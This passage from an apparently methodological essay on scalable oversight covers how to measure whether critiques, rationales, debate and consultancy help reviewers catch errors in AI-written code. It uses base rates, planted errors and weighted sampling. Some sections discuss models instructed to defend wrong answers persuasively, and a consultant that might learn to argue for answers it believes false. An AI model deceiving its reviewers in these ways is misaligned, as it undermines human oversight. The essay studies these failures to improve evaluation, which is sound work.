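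The difference matters even for a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose a weakness is five times as common in arguments for buggy code as in arguments for working code. If half the code is buggy, a piece whose argument has this weakness has an 83% chance of being buggy, and the reviewer should reject it. If only 1% is buggy, the chance is about 5%, and the reviewer should accept the code unless a missed bug is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An explanation that helps reviewers catch many bugs in the experiment could therefore help them catch almost none at work, even if it separates good code from bad equally well in both settings. Evidence from other fields also suggests that people search differently when errors are rare.

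People may still defer to a model when its answers are as likely to be wrong as right, so the objection goes a little too far if it means that even odds remove deference altogether. Rahman and colleagues' participants accepted nearly three-quarters of the consultant's answers when about half were wrong. Some of this could be persuasion and some could be trust in the machine, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The result suggests that a low catch rate at even odds is a bad sign, since reviewers would have even more reason to accept wrong answers from a reliable model. A high catch rate at even odds is much less informative.

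In a reply to *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024), one of the researchers behind the debate experiments defended the coin toss. If a model is right 90% of the time, simply deferring to it gives 90% accuracy, which leaves little room to see whether one form of supervision works better than another. Even odds give every method the same starting point. The researcher added that supervisors would in practice concentrate on the likely errors, which would push the odds back towards even. This is a good defence of the coin toss for comparing debate with consultancy. But when errors are rare, most of the problem is finding the likely ones to concentrate on.

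### Letting the model choose its answer

Roger's own proposal, open consultancy, lets the model choose which answer to defend. Roger also wants researchers to train the model, with a reward equal to the probability that the reviewer gives its chosen answer after hearing its argument. After many rounds of training, researchers use the model's choice as the final answer, without the reviewer.

The training is supposed to reward honesty. Suppose the best argument for the right answer would leave a reviewer 90% sure of it, and the best argument for the wrong answer would leave them 80% sure. In ordinary consultancy, where the model is assigned an answer at random, the reviewer accepts both arguments and is right half the time. If the model could choose which answer to argue for, training it for the highest reward would lead it to choose the right one, even if it had been inclined to deceive.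 Roger therefore thinks debate should have to beat a trained open consultant, which is harder to beat than one arguing for a random answer.

All of this assumes that the truth is easier to argue for. Another commenter on Roger's post disputes that, arguing that non-experts who hear only one side might believe a plausible argument that √3 is rational as readily as one that it is irrational. Khan and colleagues' results partly support both views, since selecting for persuasiveness helped the wrong answers more, but the right answers remained more convincing. Roger would prefer to test this by training a consultant to be convincing and seeing whether it learns to defend answers it believes are false.

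Even if the training works, it addresses a different problem from the one a software company has with an honest but fallible model, which will defend its buggy code if it believes the code works. In the forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger describes open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes rather than to catch its mistakes.

Without the training, open consultancy is a model arguing for its own answer, the form that Recchia and colleagues used. The errors are again the model's own, and people who know the model's record again have a reason to defer to it. Errors are also scarce again, and a better model would make fewer. Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions about a text. This leaves about 46 wrong answers across the three tasks of that type, compared with 384 when they assigned the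 wrong answer on every question.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges did well when the consultant had chosen the right answer and badly when it had chosen the wrong one. They also tried an open debate, in which the model defends its own choice and a second copy argues against it. Judges then caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, the pattern mentioned earlier. An open debate is much like giving a programmer a critique with every piece of code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise starts from the stronger model's answer and adds a critic, partly to avoid forcing the consultant to argue for something false.

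For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues reused the coin-toss sessions in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given anyway, instead of running new sessions. The sample therefore contains the model's real errors, but the judges had no more reason to trust the consultant than in any other coin-toss session. To study deference as well, researchers would have to run new sessions and tell judges how often the model is right.

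### A measure that doesn't depend on the odds

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, criticise both forms of consultancy as comparisons for debate. Debate may beat ordinary consultancy only because hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy is too hard to beat, because today's models mostly choose right answers and a judge who simply defers to them scores well.

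They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The agent score difference is

log(t) − log(f)

where t is the probability the reviewer gives to the right answer after hearing the model defend it, and f is the probability the reviewer gives to the wrong answer after hearing the model defend that instead. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to one. A reviewer who believes everything scores zero, however honest the model is.

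In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, this score and d′ moved in opposite directions. If we use the share of answers that people accepted in place of the probabilities, the score falls from 0.46 before the consultancy to 0.29 after it, while d′ rises slightly. People could tell right from wrong about as well as before, but their greater trust had made a wrong answer relatively more rewarding to defend. That is a problem for a company training a model on reviewers' decisions. d′ is the better measure for a company that only wants to know whether an explanation helps its reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones.

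Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. On a version of the score with a maximum of 2, debate scored about 1.4, the judge's unaided opinion 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. A single argument without questions scored 1.23, so questioning the consultant seems to have made the judge easier to mislead. Khan and colleagues found instead that their model judges became more accurate over more rounds of questions. It is unclear which result would hold for people.

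The score also averages over questions, so an explanation could do well on most code and still help one dangerous type of bug get through. Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores too, but a study with few examples of each type of bug could not measure those precisely.

### Whether errors made to order resemble real ones

All the coin-toss experiments assume that a model ordered to defend a wrong answer argues much as it would for an answer it believed. Early models did not. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended a right one, possibly because they caught it in clumsy lies. Skilled human consultants were more convincing, and fooled reviewers about 40% of the time when defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer,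 and reduced the problem by choosing wrong answers that the story made plausible. Newer models may be better at this, but Carro and colleagues still added a rule to keep their two debaters from drifting towards the same position.

Kenton and colleagues found something similar. Their judges were worse at spotting wrong answers the model had chosen than wrong answers in general. They think this is because the model chooses wrong answers on harder questions. A sincere argument might also be more convincing, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations because the questions differ.

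Assigned errors could also be harder to catch than real ones. A model told to argue for a wrong answer has a reason to leave out the passage that would expose the error, while a model that has made an honest mistake may quote that passage without noticing the problem. The catch rate for assigned errors is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the catch rate for ordinary mistakes. It is probably more informative about models that are trying to deceive, provided the model in the study tries as hard as it can to deceive when instructed to.

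A study could record several things to find out how far the two kinds of error differ:

- the answer the model gives when someone asks it directly, several times, before it receives a side to defend
- whether its argument concedes, hedges or leaves out evidence it had available
- any private notes in which it acknowledges that its side is wrong
- whether readers who don't know the assignment can guess that the model was arguing to order
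- which flaw the reviewer named when rejecting the answer.

The direct answers matter most because they let researchers separate the wrong answers the model gave as its own from those it defended only on instruction. Comparing the two groups would still mix up sincerity with difficulty, but a second model of similar skill could fix that. Suppose the first model fails 100 out of 2,000 programming problems and the second model solves 60 of those. Researchers could instruct the second model to defend the first model's buggy solutions to the 60 problems, then show half the reviewers the first model's sincere arguments and the other half the second model's arguments. Both halves would review the same code, so a difference in catch rates would have to come from the arguments. That difference could still reflect the two models' styles, which researchers could check by swapping the models' roles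 on problems that only the second model fails.

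## Planting errors in otherwise correct outputs

Researchers can also put a mistake into an output they know is correct. They then know what is wrong and where, and they can choose how serious the mistake is. They can show the unedited version to other reviewers to learn how often people would have rejected that output even without the mistake.

Airports have used this method for more than twenty years. Security officers search X-ray images of luggage for weapons, but almost no passengers carry any. Software called threat image projection inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into some of the images, usually those of 1% to 4% of bags. Officers press a button when they suspect a weapon and learn at once whether it was fictional.

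Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 officers at one European airport saw over four years. Officers who found more of the projected weapons also found more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. Overall, officers found only 79% of the auditors' items, a smaller share than of the projected weapons, so the projections overstated how much officers would catch. The software also gave no usable false-alarm rate, because officers stop many bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

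### 1. Choose error types from a record of real failures

The software company could start by counting the bugs of each type that it found in model-written code over the past year. The mix matters because an explanation may help with some types and not others. Suppose critiques raise the catch rate for faulty conditions from 30% to 60% but do nothing for missing checks. If faulty conditions make up 90% of the planted bugs but only 60% of the company's real bugs, the measured gain is 27 points and the gain in practice is 18. Researchers can detect the problem by calculating the gain for each type, and correct it by weighting each gain by that type's share of real bugs.

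In many fields, nobody knows how common each type of error is. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested how many of them AI review systems would report. Litvak drew the errors evenly from a list of 62 types because their frequencies in published papers are unknown. One could try to estimate these frequencies from what reviewers find. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the planted errors of some type, there are probably ten times as many real ones as they report. As Litvak points out, this fails for any type that reviewers never catch.

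Some omissions may be hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of what should have been there, whereas a false statement is on the page to be questioned. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. From one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (publicly fixing a study's plan before collecting data) and the assurance that the authors had reported everything they measured, and no system asked about either.

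These were AI reviewers, and people may do better. Some deletions may also not have created errors, since many honest papers have no preregistration to report, although Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it. This is easier to settle in code, where a test can show that deleting a permission check lets in people the program should keep out. The company's own count probably includes too few omissions, because it covers only bugs that someone noticed. It would make sense to plant more omissions than the count suggests and to report their catch rate separately.

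### 2. Decide who plants them

A person, a model or a fixed rule can plant the errors. Airport screening software uses a rule that inserts an image of a random weapon at a random position in an X-ray. Rules are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't account for context. People who know the work can plant subtler errors, as OpenAI's contractors did in code, but this is slow and expensive.

Language models are also an inexpensive source of errors to plant, and their bugs look convincing. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two annotators examined 196 faulty programs by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, mixed with 205 by real students. They took 84% of the model's programs for students' work and rated its errors as more typical of a beginner than the students' own (4.27 out of 5, against 3.78).

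The 84% does not prove that the two kinds are indistinguishable, because Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the annotators judged real students' programs to be students' work. If that figure was also about 84%, the annotators were guessing, but if it was 99%, they could tell the difference to some extent.

The types of error differed. Faulty conditions and boundary errors, such as stopping one item early, made up 68% of the model's bugs and 37% of the students'. Another 28% of the students' programs fitted no single category, often because the whole approach was wrong or several mistakes occurred together, compared with 7% of the model's. Keramati and colleagues had asked for exactly one logical error per program, so the instructions explain part of this difference. A bug with one clear cause is probably easier for a critique to describe, so testing on such bugs would make critiques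 look more useful than they are on messier code.

Models also repeat the same errors. On one exercise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote almost the same wrong program over and over. Fifty variants of one bug count as little more than one distinct error. Repetition shows up as a few error types that dominate the set, and as a catch rate that rises during the session as reviewers learn what to look for.

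### 3. Write down each error and its severity

For each planted error, researchers need to record the original text, the new text, the type of error and how serious it is. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, covering four types of error and three levels of seriousness. The table gives an example of each.

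| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A cited figure is slightly off | The paper credits a source with the wrong kind of method | The paper reverses a source's conclusion |
| Numbers | Abstract and main text differ in the second decimal | Two digits have changed places | Percentages add up to more than 100 |
| Mathematics | A minor term has the wrong sign | A term is missing | The units cannot match |
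| General | A typing error | Methods and results disagree | The abstract contradicts the main text |

AI reviewers generally caught more errors at the higher severity levels. If they had not, either the severity labels would have been wrong or the reviewers would have been noticing something other than the error.

These levels mostly describe how far the edit departs from the truth. A small edit can still do a lot of harm, since changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a program may cost a company a lot of money. Researchers should record the size of the change and the harm separately.

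The size of the planted error made a large difference in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026). Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by two to four points on a five-point scale. They counted disagreement with a changed score as a catch, and disagreement with a score that was about right as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate was 10%, and all the d′ values here use that rate.

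| Change to the AI's score | Catch rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |
| All planted errors | 44% | 1.1 |

The same people would have seemed almost twice as good at catching errors if every change had been four points instead of two. Two studies can therefore report very different catch rates just because one planted bigger errors.

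How often people catch a planted error also depends on the kind of error. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal social media posts and choose which German law each one broke. Of these participants, 300 had help from an AI whose advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for another. The wrong advice named either a closely related law (a near miss, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred), a related law that was too broad, or an irrelevant law, such as one on forgery of data. Near misses did the most harm. Sekwenz and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing the correct law were about ten times as high after irrelevant advice as after a near miss. A study that planted only absurd errors would therefore greatly overestimate how reliable reviewers are.

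The record should also include what a reviewer would need to know to catch the error. Dong and colleagues left out errors that nobody could verify from the video. Zubeldia and colleagues kept citation errors even though catching them often required reading the cited paper. General knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working from detailed instructions, caught 58% of the machine learning errors and 18% of the astrophysics errors. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models also knew the machine learning literature better, which would explain part of the gap.

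The record also lets researchers count rejections made for the right reason, but matching the stated reasons to the planted errors can be difficult. Litvak used a language model to do this after simpler methods failed. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak did not check how many of the unmatched comments were right, so a system could have scored well partly by making a large number of comments.

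### 4. Confirm that the original was correct

The original output may already contain an error, and agreement among experts does not always rule this out. One video in Dong and colleagues' experiment put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all twelve raters had accepted the explanation as basically correct, and one admitted not knowing enough biology to judge.

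Dong and colleagues changed 34 scores but counted only 26 as valid planted errors. They dropped the other eight because the raters disagreed about the right score or because checking it required outside knowledge. If those eight had stayed in and people had objected to them only as often as to correct scores, the catch rate would have been 36% instead of 44%. They also excluded six unchanged scores because the AI's original score was already more than a point off. Counting those as correct would have misclassified justified objections as false alarms.

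One researcher decided the right scores after reading the AI's comments, and this may have biased the scores in the AI's favour. Dong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with right scores based only on the raters' first, unaided ratings, and the raters separated planted errors from correct scores about as well as before. It is safest to screen out doubtful errors before the study starts, because dropping them after seeing the results may remove the ones that reviewers found hard.

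For code, researchers can run the tests and have a second engineer read each program before they plant any errors. Some mistakes will still get through, but when several reviewers independently object to the same line of supposedly correct code, that line probably has a real bug. Published papers also have mistakes of their own, so Zubeldia and colleagues used calculations, computer algebra and a panel of models to judge whether each complaint about the unedited papers was justified.

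### 5. Check that the edit leaves no trace

If reviewers can spot a planted error from signs of editing, without understanding the mistake, the study measures the wrong skill. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, list what can make a weapon inserted into an X-ray image look artificial, such as the wrong colour or size, odd edges or a pale halo. The two main faults are misplacement, where the weapon seems to pass through a solid object such as the heel of a shoe, and misalignment, where it lies at an odd angle when everything around it is straight. Each of these affected about one image in six, and 24% of images had at least one artefact. Artefacts were much more common when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray (45%) than in a bag (7%).

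The same researchers then measured how much these faults help officers. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 officers searched X-ray images based on 600 projections from a large European airport. Each image appeared with the weapon for some officers and without it for others. Misaligned weapons were easier to find, but misplaced ones were not. The researchers suggest that people notice an odd angle before they recognize the object, but have to notice a bomb before they can see that it passes through a shoe.

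The misaligned weapons had only a small effect on the airport's overall miss rate. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that the miss rate for these weapons would be 6.5 percentage points higher if they were straight. Only about one image in six is affected, so the overall miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate comes from comparing different images, not the same image with the weapon turned, so other differences between the images could account for some of it.

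The choice of bag mattered more. The detection rate was about 10 points lower without the images of nearly empty bags and trays, and a real attacker would presumably hide a bomb in a full bag. The equivalent mistake in code review is to plant every bug in a short, tidy function, where a model can most easily make a clean edit. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing catch rates for bugs in simple and complicated code.

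Some traces of planting an error are easy to prevent automatically. Zubeldia and colleagues had models propose the edits, and a program accepted an edit only if the passage to be replaced occurred exactly once, the citation labels stayed the same and the edited paper still compiled. Without such limits, a model might tidy the rest of the file while planting the error, and reviewers could learn to reject tidy files.

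Researchers could also have the model that planted the bugs make harmless edits to some of the correct programs, such as renaming a variable or rewording a comment. If reviewers reject these programs more often than untouched ones, they are reacting to the editing and not to bugs.

Some airports avoid the problem by preparing complete images of bags with weapons inside and checking them before use. This works only where officers cannot see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match the image. Code reviewers have nothing to compare the program with, so researchers can check every edited program in advance.

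### 6. Pilot for difficulty

Litvak's first errors were so easy that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and making the errors hard enough took several more rounds. When reviewers already catch almost everything, an explanation can help only a little, and a study needs far more data to detect any benefit. By the formula for comparing two catch rates, detecting a fall in missed errors from 50% to 25% takes about 55 judgements of wrong outputs per condition. Detecting a fall from 8% to 4%, which also halves the misses, takes about 550.

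The same problem developed gradually in the airport data. As the average detection rate rose towards 90%, officers' scores bunched together and it became harder to tell good officers from poor ones. In the first six months, 93 projections per officer were enough to distinguish them with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the last six months, it took 189 projections. The officers may have improved, but they may also have come to recognise the pictures. Each of the airport's two image libraries had about 1,000 pictures, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of its images a year. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much improvement and recognition each contributed.

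A pilot needs reviewers who work without explanations and won't take part in the main study. If researchers instead discard the bugs that the critiques fail to mention, they guarantee a good result for the critiques. Selecting the bugs that few pilot reviewers caught causes a milder problem. The pilot reviewers missed some of those bugs by chance, so reviewers in the main study will catch them more often, even without help. The comparison between conditions remains fair because both groups see the same bugs.

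The catch rate on a deliberately hard set also doesn't represent performance in ordinary work. Riz à Porta and colleagues took a quarter of their images from weapons that officers had missed on the job, where officers missed only 12% overall. This gave them enough misses to analyse, and they corrected for the oversampling when they estimated how common artefacts were.

### 7. Keep the explanation system ignorant of what was planted

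Researchers should give the tool that writes the critiques only the edited output and its usual instructions. They should withhold the original, the list of planted errors and any hint that there is something to find. Otherwise the critiques will reflect the researchers' own knowledge of the errors and won't show what the tool can find without help.

Sekwenz and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately built their explanations around the planted errors. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason for choosing it. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with no suggestion. When the advice was wrong, the first group read a justification of the wrong law, while the second read stronger arguments for the wrong law than for the others. The second group chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 46% for the first. When the advice was right, the groups scored 82% and 87%, a difference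 that could be due to chance.

Planting errors is a reasonable way to find out which format does less damage when an explanation is misleading, but it cannot show how often a real system would produce such explanations. A model that chose a nearly correct law on its own might have hedged, or argued just as well for the correct one, whereas some of the laws in the experiment came with only weak or placeholder arguments. The groups also differed in whether the screen highlighted one answer in advance, so the arguments may not explain all of the difference in their results.

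A model may also have been trained on the original text. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this by choosing papers that appeared after the knowledge cut-off of every model they used. Litvak used already public papers and has since published the planted errors, so later models may have been trained on the answers. A tool that reviews a company's private code could find the original in the version history. One sign of such access is a critique that gives the exact original number when nothing in the edited text implies it.

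Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both planted the errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' machine learning papers and, in separate sessions, looked for them. With a one-sentence instruction to review the papers, it caught 11% of the errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 64%, so planting the errors evidently gave Gemini no great advantage. Using different models for the two tasks is still an easy precaution, since a model may plant only the kinds of bug it can look for.

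Reviewers should not know which outputs have planted errors. Dong and colleagues warned their raters that the AI could be wrong but did not mention that anyone had changed its scores. Sekwenz and colleagues told participants about the wrong advice afterwards.

An explanation written without knowledge of the planted error is hardest to get for a rationale, in which a model explains its own output, because the model never made that error. If researchers plant a bug in a program and keep the model's original rationale, the rationale describes the correct program, and the mismatch may expose the bug. If they ask the model to explain the edited program, its explanation may mention the bug. If they tell it to defend the program regardless, they are assigning it a wrong answer, which raises doubts about whether the rationale is sincere. Planted errors are therefore better suited to testing critiques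 than rationales.

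## Oversampling the model's own errors and weighting the results

To test a rationale, researchers need mistakes the model made by itself. Even a very reliable model makes plenty of these if it does enough work. A company with 10,000 pieces of model-written code may have about 100 buggy ones, but it doesn't know which ones, and checking them all would take experts thousands of hours.

With enriched sampling, experts need to check far fewer outputs. Researchers use an easily obtained sign of error to pick out the outputs most likely to be wrong, and experts check those and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers then judge a set in which errors are much more common than usual, and the researchers weight the results to reflect ordinary use.

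### A worked example

Suppose a critic (a model that looks for flaws) flags 500 of the 10,000 pieces. Experts check all 500 and find 60 bugs. They also check 500 pieces drawn at random from the other 9,500 and find 2. Each piece in this random sample represents 19 pieces (9,500 / 500), so the 2 bugs represent 38. The estimate for the whole pool is therefore 60 + 38 = 98 bugs.

Reviewers catch 30 of the 60 flagged bugs and neither of the two unflagged bugs. Their raw catch rate is 30 out of 62, or 48%, and their weighted catch rate is 30 out of 98, or 31%. The raw rate is too high because nearly all the bugs in the sample are the kind the critic can find.

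The weights come from the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool for surveys that give some people a higher chance of selection than others. If πᵢ is the probability that item i enters the sample, each sampled item counts 1/πᵢ times:

estimated number of errors = Σ 1/πᵢ

weighted catch rate = Σ (cᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ)

Both sums run over the errors in the sample, and cᵢ is 1 if the reviewer caught the error and 0 if not. π is 1 for flagged code and 1/19 for the rest. The method works only if every piece of code had some chance of being selected. If the experts had checked only flagged code, weighting could not have accounted for the other 38 bugs.

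The false-alarm rate needs the same correction. Suppose reviewers reject 88 of the 440 correct pieces the critic flagged, perhaps because the code looks odd, and 15 of the 498 correct pieces it did not flag. The raw false-alarm rate is 11%, but the weighted rate is 3.8%.

### How much two bugs can matter

The weighted catch rate depends heavily on what the experts and reviewers found in the random sample.

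| Bugs in the 500 unflagged pieces | Estimated bugs in the pool | Weighted catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50% |
| One, missed | 79 | 38% |
| Two, both missed | 98 | 31% |
| Two, one caught | 98 | 50% |
| Two, both caught | 98 | 69% |
| Four, all missed | 136 | 22% |

Any of these results could easily have come from the same pool. Finding two bugs in 500 pieces is compatible with anything from about 5 to 137 bugs among the 9,500.

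The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number. If wᵢ is the weight of each error (1/πᵢ), it is

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 98² / (60 × 1² + 2 × 19²) ≈ 12

The 62 bugs therefore give about as precise an estimate of the overall catch rate as 12 bugs drawn at random would. This rule of thumb assumes that reviewers find flagged and unflagged bugs about equally hard to catch. Reviewing 1,000 pieces drawn at random would have taken the same expert time, and those pieces would have contained about ten bugs, so using the critic yielded six times as many bugs but hardly improved the estimate.

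With 1,000 checks, the effective sample size is largest when the chance of checking a piece is proportional to the square root of its chance of being wrong. Flagged pieces are 30 times as likely to be wrong as the others (12% against 0.4%), so experts should check them at about 5.5 times the rate of the others. Checking every flagged piece would mean a rate 19 times as high, which makes the effective sample size smaller.

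| Pieces that experts check | Bugs found, on average | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 10 | 10 |
| All 500 flagged, 500 others | 62 | 12 |
| 224 flagged, 776 others | 30 | 16 |
| 2,500 at random | 25 | 25 |
| All 500 flagged, 2,000 others | 68 | 40 |

Researchers should also report the results for flagged bugs separately. Thirty catches out of 60 is a rate of 50%, with a 95% range of about 38% to 62%. This estimate is reasonably firm for bugs the critic can find, even if the rate for all bugs remains uncertain.

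### Signs that an output may be wrong

A model's confidence is the easiest sign of error to obtain. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) used confidence scores to estimate how often image and data classifiers were wrong. They divided the items into groups, then favoured items the model was less certain about when sampling within each group. For a classifier that misread 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as one from about 900 random labels. On a small breast-cancer dataset, the scores predicted errors poorly, and using them without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

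Oversampling low-confidence answers misses the errors a model makes confidently, which may be the ones reviewers are most likely to accept. On Xu and colleagues' questions about deceptive AI assistants, confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong.

Researchers can also look for outputs on which two models disagree. This fails when both make the same mistake. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of items that both get wrong is

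p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of items, and disagreement between them will expose 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, both will be wrong on 2.3% of items, and disagreement will expose only about 53% of the better model's errors.

That correlation is an average from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), in which pairs of models judged whether statements were true. Simple classifiers called probes extracted the verdicts from the models' internal activity. When the better model of a pair accepted a false statement, the other disagreed only about two-fifths of the time. With the models' plain answers, disagreement often exposed far fewer of these errors, partly because the models tended to answer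 yes.

Choosing models from different families barely helped. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Other papers also suggest that models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, so disagreement may become less useful as models improve.

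*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports some contrary evidence. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for planted defects in the instructions for a team of AI agents. Each company's model missed different defects, and together they found them all. Combining models may work less well on natural errors, since different models often make the same mistakes.

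An automatic critic can find errors that the original model made confidently, but it often stops before finding them all. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), three models from 2024 found 70% to 94% of security flaws in files of C code that contained one flaw each. When a file had nine flaws, models typically found three or four. These misses matter less for sampling than for writing critiques, because one flag is enough to send the whole file to an expert.

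Using the same critic to find the bugs and to write the critiques would bias the study. Suppose reviewers with critiques catch 30 of the 60 flagged bugs, reviewers without them catch 16, and neither group catches any unflagged bugs. The critiques then raise the catch rate by 23 percentage points among the flagged bugs, but by only 14 among all of the estimated 98 bugs. Choosing the sample with a different critic, or with a signal unrelated to critics, would be fairer.

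Researchers can use complaints from users to find errors that caused real trouble. But people complain only about faults they notice, so a program that crashes will generate more complaints than one that rounds a figure incorrectly. Errors in popular features will also be over-represented.

Later outcomes can reveal errors that everyone missed at the time. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies, describes one by Sui and colleagues that used 48 normal scans and 52 scans of oesophageal cancers. All the hospital's radiologists had missed these cancers, which laboratory tests later confirmed. Unaided readers did unusually badly on this set compared with the other studies in the review, as one would expect, because it contained no cancers that radiologists had caught. Weighting the result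 back to ordinary practice would require adding some cancers that radiologists had caught and knowing how many they had caught in total.

### Verification bias

A sample of errors that people have already found tends to leave out the errors that are hard to find. Verification bias arises when only suspicious cases get a definitive check. If doctors biopsy only lumps that look dangerous on a scan, nobody counts most of the cancers that looked harmless, and the scan appears to catch a larger share of cancers than it does.

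The breast ultrasound study by Kwon and colleagues may have this problem. All 129 cancers had laboratory confirmation, so the study could not include cancers that nobody biopsied. On the scan, 106 of them were already in the most suspicious category. The radiologists' catch rate of about 95% may therefore be higher than it would be for all cancers of the kind they see.

In the code example, experts who checked only the flagged pieces would find 60 bugs. The researchers would report a catch rate of 50% and have no evidence of the other 38 bugs. Checking a random sample of unflagged code corrects this, but only for bugs the experts recognise.

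### Estimating what two searches missed

Researchers can estimate how many errors they have missed by searching the same outputs twice, independently. Suppose search A finds 30 errors, search B finds 25, and 15 appear in both. A found 15 of B's 25 errors, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all the errors, its 30 errors imply a total of 50. The two searches found 40 different errors between them, so both missed about ten.

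This is capture–recapture, and in general

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to a count of fish in Denmark in 1896 and a count of waterfowl in 1930. Chapman's version for small samples adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives 49.4 here. Webster and Kemp calculate that the usual estimates are often too small. Software engineers have used the method on bugs since 1992, treating each inspector's list as one search.

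The calculation assumes that a bug found by B is no easier for A to find than any other bug. Suppose the code also contains 50 subtle bugs that neither search could find. The counts are still 30, 25 and 15, and the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 100. Some versions allow for differences between bugs, such as the one used in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which lets both the bugs' difficulty and the testers' skill vary. But no version can estimate from the counts alone the number of bugs that every search is bound to miss.

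Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by using incomplete logs to count an AI agent's actions in runs where the true total was known, roughly 330 per run. Estimates from two logs that lost records during the same outages were about 54 actions too low on average, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the state of the data after the agent had finished, raised this to 269 of 277. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults.) In simulations where the assumptions failed, the intervals sometimes stayed almost as narrow as before, so a narrow interval did not mean the estimate was accurate.

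Two critics built on similar models are likely to have the same weakness as the two logs. Pairing a critic with an expert or a record of crashes would probably work better. In Kwon and colleagues' study, the AI flagged five cancers that all six radiologists had missed without its help, while at least one radiologist found 12 cancers that the AI missed.

Capture–recapture can also overestimate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citations with two automatic searches, one by label and one by name. Only 21% of the citations found by label were also found by name, because an author needs to use only one of the two. This small overlap inflated the estimate. False finds have the same effect, since a "bug" that isn't real will rarely appear in both lists. Experts should therefore confirm every bug before anyone calculates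 the total.

### How radiologists choose their cases

Most studies of AI assistance in radiology use heavily enriched samples. Across the 34 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, cancers made up 49% of the cases on average. Kwon and colleagues included every eligible cancer from a six-year period and drew an equal number of harmless cases at random.

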